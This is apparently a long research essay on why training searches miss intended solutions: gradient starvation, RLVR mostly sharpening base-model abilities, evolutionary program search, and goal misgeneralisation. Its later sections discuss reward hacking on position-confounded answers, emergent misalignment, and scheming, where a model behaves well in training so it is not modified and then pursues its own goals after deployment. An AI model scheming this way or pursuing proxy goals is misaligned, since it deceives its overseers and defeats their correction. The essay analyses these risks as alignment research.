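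The accompanying theorem is about two features that overlap slightly, in networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their weights. It shows that making the stronger feature stronger reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The remedy that the paper proposes, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs:

loss = sum of log(1 + e^(−yf)) + (λ/2) × sum of f².

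The network can no longer lower its loss by becoming ever more confident based on one feature. In the calculation, each example's influence stops depending on the other examples. In the experiment, the network learned a curved boundary with a wide margin.

Starvation differs from the other failures because the search reaches its objective. The straight boundary classifies every training point correctly, so the loss is almost zero. But the network hasn't learned a feature the designer may have wanted, and this matters only on new data where the easy feature is wrong. Starvation could therefore produce proxy goals, which agree with the intended goal in training but differ from it elsewhere. If the easy feature is just as reliable on new data, however, ignoring weaker ones protects the network from overfitting.

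Whether an easy pattern helps or harms learning depends on how much error it leaves. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a network that has learned only x₁ still has two thirds of its original squared error, which leaves plenty of pressure to learn the other terms. In the separated crescents, the easy pattern leaves almost no error, so there is almost no pressure to learn anything more.

### How much does width help?

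Widening the network helped greatly with Safran and Shamir's poor minima, but it does little to prevent starvation. Starvation appeared in a network with 500 hidden units on a two-dimensional problem, and the theorem predicts it for extremely wide networks.

Barak and colleagues varied the width of networks learning a sparse parity, the parity of three bits out of 40. Wider networks learned faster up to a point, after which learning time levelled off. If SGD had been searching at random, ten times as many units would have meant roughly ten times as many tries, and learning time would have kept falling.

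A network can avoid the wait if it is wide enough to contain a unit for every possibility. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) constructs a network that identifies any k-bit parity of D bits from a single gradient measurement, even a fairly imprecise one. The network has k units for every set of k − 1 inputs. With three relevant bits out of 100, it needs 3 × 4,950 = 14,850 units, and with six it needs about 450 million. A single unit can also identify the parity from one measurement if the measurement is precise enough to detect a very small difference. More possibilities therefore require more width, more precision or more training time.

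### Supplying the missing steps

The alternative is to change what the loss rewards. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, each showing a line that slopes up or down. An input was a set of k pictures, and its label was the parity of their slopes. One network scored each picture, and a second combined the scores into an answer.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained this system in two ways. In end-to-end training, the only feedback was whether the final answer was right. In the other, the first network also received the slope of each line as a training label. The end-to-end system learned far more slowly, even though it trained for 20,000 steps and the other for only 2,500, and with larger k it made no visible progress. They traced the gap to the gradients, which were much noisier and less informative without the slope labels.

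Changing the inputs can have a similar effect. For x₁x₂x₃ with fair random bits, the label averages zero whatever the value of x₁. If each bit is +1 three quarters of the time, the label averages 0.25 when x₁ is +1 and −0.25 when x₁ is −1. The value of an irrelevant bit doesn't change the average, so the relevant bits can be identified individually. Barak and colleagues note that several groups have proved that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs have helpful structure of this kind.

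The bias has to suit the problem. For a parity of 15 bits, the same bias gives averages of only ±0.00006, and raising them to ±0.23 requires bits that are +1 about 95% of the time. A trainer who needs the network to work on fair bits could use a curriculum that starts with biased bits and gradually makes them fairer, but the loss would then no longer be fixed.

These remedies require someone to know at least roughly what the steps are, the objection Lehman and Stanley raised to graded tasks for evolved robots. The staircase is the exception, because the target already contains the steps and SGD finds their order without help. How many real tasks have this structure is an open question, since Abbe and colleagues proved their results for unstructured random inputs, while images and text are highly structured.

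Even with every intermediate answer provided, a learner may still have to search at each step. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a task made of a chain of L parities, one over two bits and the rest over three. If a network had to learn each parity separately, the task would be as hard as a three-bit parity, which is far easier than one long parity. But a three-bit parity still has a leap of 3, so by the paper's account, a network would not be expected to learn the chain this way from a number of examples merely proportional to the chain's length.

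## Do language models meet the same obstacles when trained or used to search?

Gradient descent on a parity of many variables gets almost no useful signal until it has found many of those variables together. A language model rewarded only for correct final answers can have a similar problem, because a solution that fails because of one mistake scores the same as nonsense. Language models can also do part of the searching by rewriting programs, which an evolutionary algorithm then selects among. This raises the older question of whether a search should keep low-scoring candidates.

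### When every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, starts from a base model, which has already learned from a large body of text. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. A common version, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares them with one another. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the resulting score, the advantage, as

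A_i = (r_i − r̄)/(σ + ε).

Here r_i is 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, r̄ is the group's mean reward, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 is correct. The mean reward is 0.0625, so the correct attempt is 0.9375 above it and each wrong one is 0.0625 below. Dividing by σ, which is about 0.24, gives advantages of 3.87 and −0.26. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the gradient.

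If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains a success is 1 − 0.9999^16, or about 0.16%.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with any signal | Chance of any signal in 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 27% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 3.1% |

This is a plateau rather than a misleading slope, and unlike the sparse parities, it has no faint gradient for training to accumulate. But the model's success rate on a problem can change even while that problem gives no signal, because the same network learns from the other problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes hard problems solvable in this way. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 9,500 attempts. If training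 on easier problems raises that 40% to 60%, it succeeds about once in 165 attempts, and the share of groups with a signal rises from 0.17% to 9%. The easier problems act as stepping stones, like the early terms of a staircase function.

### Does training reach anything the base model could not?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images.

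The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained model when each had 128 attempts per problem. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

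A model can guess a right answer after faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the attempts on the hardest solvable problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 they checked, so lucky guesses don't explain most of the problems it can solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mainly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce, which researchers call sharpening.

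The best-known reply is ProRL, a 2025 project whose developers argue that longer training can expand the set of problems a model solves, especially outside the areas its base model knows well. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights using GRPO, added a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy, and periodically reset that copy so training could continue. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared the second version of ProRL's model with its base model on 3,404 questions, allowing at least 1,024 attempts at each.

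| Who solved the question | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the base model | 175 |
| Only the ProRL model | 48 |
| Neither | 793 |

ProRL reached some new solutions, mostly outside mathematics, but lost more than three times as many. The first version improved greatly on a hard graph-colouring task without solving any questions that the base model couldn't. It was right on 96% of first attempts, compared with 12% for the base model, but both models solved every question when given 2,048 attempts.

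Part of the dispute is about what it means to say that a model "could not" solve a problem. Wu and colleagues note that a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, however tiny. A model that solves a problem in 1 of every 10,000 attempts on average has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts, so the same model could pass one test and fail the next. If training raised the success rate from one in a billion to one in ten, most users would reasonably call that a new ability.

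Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, tried to avoid tests that base models can already solve almost completely. They collected 181 school-level competition problems that at least one of their models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, including 41 that none of the base models solved. RLVR-trained models, including ProRL's, still did poorly. The problems are solvable, because the researchers kept only those that GPT-5-Mini or o4-mini-high had solved in two attempts.

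### What has 2026 settled?

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object to using a fall in pass@256 as evidence that a model has learned nothing new. They tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable early in training. This gain didn't show in pass@256 because a larger number of problems went from solvable to unsolvable.

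They think the losses come from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 (the success measured by pass@256). Further training on that problem can't add to what the model can solve, but it concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. In their experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised first-attempt accuracy on two test sets only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. This resembles the hitchhiking on the royal-road functions, where strong reward for one success removed material the search needed later.

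Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics. The starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning, a case that Yue and colleagues had mostly left open. Yang split each gain into the parts that came from answering before the length limit, being right more often, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting losses in the reverse direction, the last part added at most 2.1 percentage points. When the limit was tight, most of the change came from whether the model finished in time. Of the 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, 3.5% held up after more attempts or a closer reading.

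The test counts a problem as unsolved after only eight failed attempts, so if anything it should overstate how many new problems models learn to solve. However, the main physics set included only problems that one starting model could sometimes solve, which left fewer that could count as newly solved. Yang checked the result on 671 physics problems without that filter.

Two smaller studies show why it is too simple to say that training only sharpens abilities a model already has. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, argue for sharpening based on a one-billion-weight model, but that model's pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose association with reasoning was near zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. These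 features don't necessarily let the model solve new problems, but they suggest that training can build something new as well as reweight what was already there.

These results leave little doubt that the usual RLVR recipes improve a model's reliability on problems it can already solve much more than they expand the range of problems it can solve. They don't establish a limit on reinforcement learning itself, because most of the evidence comes from openly released models with at most 32 billion weights, and changing the recipe can change the result.

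### Getting a signal from failure

Partial credit for correct intermediate steps could distinguish one failed attempt from another, but whether it is necessary is less clear. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a proof that, in some settings, learning from final answers is harder than learning from supervised steps by at most a polynomial factor in the length of the solution, though that factor can still be large. It also cites theory showing that reinforcement learning often needs a base model that already gives good solutions a reasonable probability.

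Cai and colleagues combined easier problems with help from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they sorted problems by how many attempts the model being trained needed, up to 256. They trained it to imitate worked solutions to 20 problems, ten it had solved after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten it had only just failed to solve within 256. They then trained it with GRPO on a range of problems chosen so that it would still succeed on many of them. Averaged across five models, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models and 10.3 points higher than with ordinary RLVR.

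That is a large gain from about 60 worked solutions per model, though the comparison with ordinary RLVR doesn't separate the effect of the solutions from that of the ordering. Two other studies provide independent evidence that the solutions matter. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base at every number of attempts they tested. Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same problems by imitation and by reinforcement learning. Imitation kept or widened the range of problems the model could solve on all six tests, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four.

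Hints have helped less. Yang's 20 models included two trained with hints, QuestA and KnowRL, whose net gain in reach was at most 1.8 percentage points. Yang also trained an 8-billion-weight model on physics problems it almost never solved, supplying the physical setup in five different ways. None of the five ways clearly beat plain reinforcement learning on new problems, although the experiment was small.

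A model can also learn directly from its failures. If a wrong answer earns −1 and training doesn't subtract the group mean, a group of attempts that all failed still pushes the model away from those attempts. Chen and colleagues found that training only on such groups raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. This works somewhat like novelty search, since it discourages attempts the model has already made, but it doesn't indicate which alternative to try.

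The full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives the most weight to problems with no successes and skips those the model often solves. The table shows first-attempt accuracy and pass@256 for one 7-billion-weight model.

| Test | Base model | GRPO | Bayesian Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 77.5 / 93.0 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 10.8 / 46.7 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

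The method mostly preserved the range of problems the base model could solve rather than extending it. Pass@256 rose by 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 0.2 points on another test, and did not change on a third. It rose by ten points on AIME 2025, but that competition has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three more problems solved.

A bonus for novelty, like those used in video games, would also give a signal to a group of answers that are all wrong, but group-relative training could then reinforce an odd mistake as strongly as a solution. Suppose all 16 answers are wrong and the most unusual one earns a bonus of 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus, so that answer gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as a single correct answer would get. Since most problems have far more odd mistakes than solutions, the search could wander as it did in the maze without outer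 walls. A designer could avoid the rescaling by adding the bonus after the division, but would still have to decide which differences between answers matter.

Making the output more random isn't enough either. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

### Searching by rewriting programs

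Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, is an evolutionary search that uses language models to produce mutations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. Unlike the evolution strategies that researchers use to fine-tune language models, AlphaEvolve changes only the programs and leaves the model's weights fixed.

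A language model can mutate a program by making a large, sensible change, such as replacing one sorting method with another. A random change of the same size would almost always break the program. Using a language model should therefore help a search get past low-scoring intermediate programs that small random mutations cannot get past.

AlphaEvolve also maintains variety among its programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it can divide the population into islands that evolve separately, or use MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into cells by features such as length. However, only correct, top-ranked programs enter the database, so the variety is limited to good programs.

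*CodeEvolve* (2025) tests an open system of the same type. When packing 32 circles into a square, the full method beat AlphaEvolve's result, but plain evolution and repeated prompting from the starting program did not. With 26 circles, plain evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full method. Further tests showed that MAP-Elites was an important part of the method. This supports keeping a varied archive, though not necessarily one that includes bad programs.

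*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. It starts with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The agent rewrites its own program, for example by adding a better editing tool, and the new version is scored on a coding test. Every version that still runs and can still edit code goes into an archive, whatever its score. Any agent in the archive can be picked to rewrite itself next, but agents with higher scores and fewer working children are more likely to be picked.

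Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds and compared it with three altered versions. The starting agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which uses problems from real software projects, and 14% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

| Version | How it chooses the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Any archived agent, by the odds above | 50.0% | 38.0% |
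| Greedy | Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Fixed modifier | From the archive, but the starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The version without an archive did worst, but it built on the latest agent rather than the best one, even after a harmful change. Its failure mainly shows that a search does worse when it can't return to earlier agents. The greedy version is the right comparison for a search that keeps only the best agent, and it still nearly doubled the starting score on SWE-bench.

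### Were the low-scoring ancestors necessary?

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the archive let the search get past deceptive drops in score. A greedy search would not have built on either agent, so it would not have followed this particular route to the best one.

Other routes to 50% may not have needed them. The full method also spreads its attempts across many parents, including several that score well, so some or all of its advantage over the greedy version could come from variety among good agents. Testing a version that kept an archive but discarded every agent scoring below its parent would separate the two explanations. The scores are also noisy, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so an agent that scored slightly below its parent may not have been worse.

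The size of the advantage is uncertain too. On Polyglot's 50 tasks, scores of 38% and 30% mean 19 and 15 tasks solved. Three runs of the full method averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck in the full method's score is unlikely to explain the advantage. Repeated greedy runs would show how much luck affected the greedy score.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), develops the idea further. It guides its search by the performance of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. This is a direct attempt to measure whether an agent is a good stepping stone, and it comes close to Kistemaker and Whiteson's advice to compare candidates by what their descendants are likely to achieve. But an agent needs descendants before anyone can measure them, so the search has to explore some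 unpromising agents first.

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, hand-written procedure to decide what an agent should change. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this restriction with a system that can rewrite that procedure as well. Its experiments again include a version without the archive, which is a useful control but can't answer the question about low-scoring ancestors without a greedy version as well.

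### Who supplied the stepping stones?

The success of language models is a serious problem for the strong claim that most ambitious objectives mislead a search. Pretraining uses gradient descent to reduce the model's error in predicting the next piece of text, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then rewards correct answers. Models trained on objectives like these can now contribute to research mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports new constructions found with AlphaEvolve, and cites new results on how hard it is to solve problems such as the travelling salesman problem even approximately.

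Lehman and Stanley could reply that nobody trained these models by rewarding resemblance to a finished theorem. Mathematical ability came from the much broader task of predicting text, which fits their view that useful things often turn up on the way to something else. This is partly true, but it weakens the advice to drop objectives. If a broad enough fixed objective can produce abilities nobody specified, the choice of objective matters more than whether there is one.

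Their better reply is that human work had already supplied the stepping stones. Pretraining text contains textbooks, worked examples and proofs, which people with many different aims produced over centuries of searching. A model that learns from them doesn't have to rediscover the steps. The RLVR results fit this explanation, since training relies heavily on solutions the base model can already produce, and a few dozen worked solutions from a stronger model can help it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

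Program search also depends on human knowledge. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes DeepEvolve, which looks up outside research before proposing changes. On a task of predicting molecular properties, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.815 with this research but only to 0.797 without it. People also shape the objective. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. The system then pursued a fixed objective, but one the experts had repeatedly revised in response to what earlier searches found.

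Human examples aren't always necessary, though. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point to AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go from scratch by playing against itself and became better than any human player. Its objective was always to win, but its opponent improved at the same rate, so it won some games even as a beginner, and better play kept earning more reward than worse play. A fixed list of hard mathematics problems doesn't adjust to a weak model's ability in this way.

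## Could missing stepping stones decide which goals a network learns?

A language model can fail to learn a skill because none of its attempts earns a reward. A network might fail to acquire a goal for a similar reason, if every route to that goal passes through versions of it that earn too little reward. The network would then keep some simpler goal, and its training score might not show the difference.

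### The argument in steps

1. Training changes a network's weights only according to their effect on the loss or the reward. Two networks with different goals and identical behaviour in training get the same score.
2. A half-formed version of a complex goal may score worse than a simple proxy goal. This is a misleading slope. If the half-formed version scores the same as the proxy, the network is on a plateau.
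3. The network therefore learns the proxy first, by following a slope that really does lower the loss.
4. Once the proxy fits the training data, little gradient is left to push the network toward the complex goal. This is a plateau, and gradient starvation is one way it can arise.

Suppose a household robot should put each mug where its owner wants it. The table shows the share of mugs the robot places correctly in two kinds of training data.

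| What the robot does | Owner wants the sink 95% of the time | Owner always wants the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Carries every mug to the sink | 95% | 100% |
| Tries to work out the owner's wishes, with frequent mistakes | 80% | 80% |
| Works out the owner's wishes reliably | 100% | 100% |

In the first kind of data, a better solution lies beyond a dip of 15 points, so the search could be stuck. In the second, even a search with unlimited power would find nothing better than going to the sink. An outside observer would see the robot carry mugs to the sink in both cases. But missing stepping stones are a problem only in the first case, where the intended goal is hard to reach. In the second, the data don't require that goal.

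The dip in the first column may also be avoidable. A robot could keep its habit of using the sink but add an exception for owners who point at a shelf. Each exception like this would raise its score slightly, and gradient descent may find them easily. It is less clear whether a long list of exceptions would ever turn into the intended goal, since it could remain a more elaborate proxy.

### When fixed rules beat learning

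The closest evidence from neuroevolution concerns networks that learn during their lifetime by changing their own connections in response to experience. Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues (2009) argued in *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn* that this ability is a deceptive target for evolution. If learning adds only a little fitness at first, a fixed rule that suits the task is an easier way to gain fitness, and evolution settles on that rule.

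The experiments used a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a choice between left and right. Usually, one arm holds a large reward and the other a small one, and the rewards sometimes swap places. In an invented example of the trap, the large reward is 1, the small one is 0.2, and they swap after 10 of 20 trials.

| Behaviour | Total over 20 trials |
|---|---|
| Always turns left, where the large reward starts | 12 |
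| Changes arm on every trial, whatever it finds | 12 |
| Changes arm on every trial, but crashes in a fifth of them | 9.6 |
| Changes arm only after finding the small reward | 19.2 |

A network that changes arm on every trial has part of what learning requires, because it no longer always makes the same choice. This doesn't raise its score, so the search is on a plateau. If the new connections also make the network steer badly, its score falls, which leads the search away from learning. A network with everything learning requires scores far higher than both.

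Risi and colleagues used a maze with an adjustable amount of deception, and found that novelty search significantly outperformed fitness-based search. A network that switches arms of the maze behaves differently from one that always turns left, so it can count as novel even when the two score equally. In a follow-up, *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search* (2010), Risi, Hughes and Stanley analysed the runs in more depth and found that novelty search discovered behaviours that could serve as stepping stones to learning and that fitness-based search missed.

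In *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors*, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2014) adapted the T-maze in three ways to require communication, memory or learning. Selection for fitness often converged on simple behaviours that did none of these, while novelty search often evolved the desired ones. Lehman and Miikkulainen attribute the failures of fitness selection to the need to accumulate neural structure that brings no immediate benefit. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe this as circuitry that "doesn't help until it works". This is mostly a plateau, where fitness stays flat, though the paper calls it deception.

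These experiments support the second and third steps of the argument, but they match learned goals only loosely. The fixed rule in a T-maze is a behavior that can be described without calling it a goal. More importantly, the fixed rule never got the full score. The task required learning, which fitness-based search failed to find. In the best-known experiments on learned goals, by contrast, the proxies get the full training reward.

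### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

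Success rates alone can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where it had been moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent running right often runs into the coin anyway, and the standard agent's small advantage could come from avoiding lava and monsters better.

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent was aiming at. In training, the coin stood next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to seek the wall. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies, even though they were trained together on the same reward.

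Their other experiments produced further proxies:

- Agents trained to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- Agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem 89% of the time.
- Agents rewarded for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, went on to collect every key in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, although half the keys were useless.

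The last case comes closest to a stepping stone that became a goal. Agents must collect keys to open chests, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that they may learn to pursue keys because they collect them more often than they receive the reward. They expect proxies in general to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because proxies either depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback.

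But they argue that the training data fit several goals equally well, not that the intended goal was out of reach. In their explanation, the network's inductive biases, its built-in preferences among solutions that fit, decided between those goals. Their fix supports this, because agents were much more likely to learn to go for the coin when just 2% of training levels placed it randomly. If an agent that ignores a moved coin still hits it about 55% of the time, it loses less than 1% of total reward by ignoring the coin in those levels, yet that was enough to change the learned goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

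So CoinRun is a case of "not required by the data", because its agents learned to seek the coin when the training levels required it.

### When the data do require the intended goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, come nearer to separating the two explanations. They varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Whenever that share is above zero, an agent must pursue the intended goal to earn the most reward in training, even if the advantage over pursuing the proxy is slight.

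Ordinary training draws levels at random from a fixed mix. Agents trained this way kept pursuing the proxy until the share reached around 10% in two of the three tasks, which were versions of the cheese maze and of the keys and chests. In the third task, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, the threshold was around 1%. Below these thresholds, agents missed a better solution even though the reward favoured it.

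This could still be a matter of weak pressure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the distinguishing levels are rarer than training's margin of error, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere counts as approximately optimal. Their remedy is to select levels by regret, the gap between what the agent earned in a level and the most that any policy could have earned there:

regret = best possible return − agent's return.

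Suppose a network that pursues the proxy goal gets no reward in the 1% of levels where that goal differs from the intended one, and the full reward of 1 in the rest. Its average shortfall is 0.01 in the ordinary mix of levels, but rises to 1 if the training method finds the levels where the goals differ and uses only those. In the experiments, networks trained with the strongest regret-based method learned the intended goal in all three tasks, even when the goals differed in only one level in 100,000.

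The same kind of network could therefore represent and learn the intended goal, but the mix of levels stopped it from doing so under ordinary training. Training for much longer in the dish task also helped slightly, which suggests that progress toward the goal was very slow rather than blocked. But success with a changed mix doesn't show that a network that had already settled on a proxy could have abandoned it under the original mix.

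The strongest method also had the unrealistic advantage of calculating the best possible return exactly. More practical versions used the best return seen so far, and one of them did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests task. Agents rarely earned a high return on the distinguishing levels by chance, so their past returns gave no evidence that they could do better. Like a reward for correct answers, a regret estimate based on past successes can't guide training toward a success until the agent has achieved it at least once.

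### The order in which goals arrive

If the argument is right, what a network learns first should influence what it learns later. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents in small mazes, each trained to reach an object with a particular shape and colour. They trained 12 agents on one object and 96 on two objects, one after the other, for three million steps per stage. They then offered each agent many pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first.

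The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted the more popular one in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Features the agents learned to value in the first stage kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new object's other feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

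A toy calculation, similar to but simpler than the model that Brown and Young fit to their data, reproduces the effect. An agent's attraction to an object is the value of the object's colour plus the value of its shape, and training raises both values equally until they sum to 4. An agent trained on a red diamond ends with 2 for red and 2 for diamond. If it then trains on a red cross, its attraction starts at 2 because of the red, so red and cross gain only 1 each.

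| Training order | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Both agents get the full reward in their latest stage, and both have trained on the same two objects, yet they prefer different shapes. Brown and Young found that training order also had strong effects in the real agents, and they connect the weaker learning of new features to gradient starvation.

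This is good evidence for the fourth step of the argument. It also shows that the path of training can decide a goal even when nothing is unreachable. The agent never had to value crosses for their own sake in the second stage, because following red worked. A stricter test would add a reward that only an agent with the new preference could collect, and measure how long the old preference delays the new one.

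### Goals in language models

A language-model version of CoinRun is easy to build. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every multiple-choice question in one training set was option A. Every training label was right, but as with the coin, no example penalised the proxy, and the model learned to choose answers by position. Its behaviour also shifted on kinds of data it had not trained on.

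Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow domain, such as harmful advice, produces a model that is misaligned much more broadly. This is called emergent misalignment, and *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes it alongside goal misgeneralisation as a case of models generalising in unintended ways. A model that behaved badly only in that domain would also fit the training data, so the broader change wasn't required. Because the change appears after such narrow training, it is unlikely that the model built the new behaviour piece by piece. It may instead have strengthened something that was already there.

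None of these language-model studies separates "unreachable" from "not required", because in each of them the unintended behaviour already fits the training data.

### The same argument applied to scheming

Missing stepping stones could block both the goals that people want a model to have and the goals that they fear. One such fear is scheming, also called deceptive alignment, where "deceptive" has its everyday meaning. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) summarises the concern that a very capable model could understand how its developers are training it, behave well so that they do not modify it, and pursue its own goals after deployment.

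According to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, a model needs three things to scheme: a goal that extends beyond the current training step, an understanding that training is selecting it for some objective, and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually end. If all three had to appear together before any of them increased reward, training would need a large leap to reach scheming, as it does to learn a parity of several variables. A model with only the first might even lose reward by pursuing its long-term goal openly. Training would then follow a misleading slope away from scheming.

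However, the parts may not have to appear together. A model can learn how AI training works by predicting text about it, and knowing what graders reward is useful whatever the model's goals are. That would leave a much smaller step, from a goal about the present task to one about the longer term.

Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) centers on whether the order of learning affects which model training produces. If training has low path dependence, it reaches much the same model by any route, and stepping stones matter little. If path dependence is high, the result depends on which kind of model training reaches first. Hubinger argued that scheming is likely in both cases. For high path dependence, he reasoned that improving a proxy until it matches the intended goal takes many changes with shrinking returns, whereas a model that starts to comply for its own ends performs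 well on the training objective all at once.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers the objection that training moves in small steps, each of which has to increase reward, so it might not reach scheming. Carlsmith takes this seriously but does not think it rules scheming out. He estimates a probability of about 25% that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer, given a goal-directed model sophisticated enough to scheme.

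Hubinger's comparison is weakest when a harmless proxy already earns full reward, which is also when the fourth step of the argument is strongest. No gradient then remains to turn the proxy into a long-term goal that gives the network a reason to comply. For scheming to develop, training would have to be hard enough that the proxy kept failing, and there would have to be a short route to scheming from there. Anyone who predicts that missing stepping stones will block intended goals, or that they will block scheming, needs to explain why the other is easier to reach. The experiments on coins, cheese and coloured shapes don't measure how easy either is to reach.

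### Choosing among goals a network already has

The strongest reply to this argument is that pretraining changes the starting point. A language model has read about people with almost every kind of goal, and it can write in the voice of any of them. If it already represents the intended goal, later training only has to make the model act on that goal more often, rather than build it from parts that score badly. The finding that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities a base model already has supports this.

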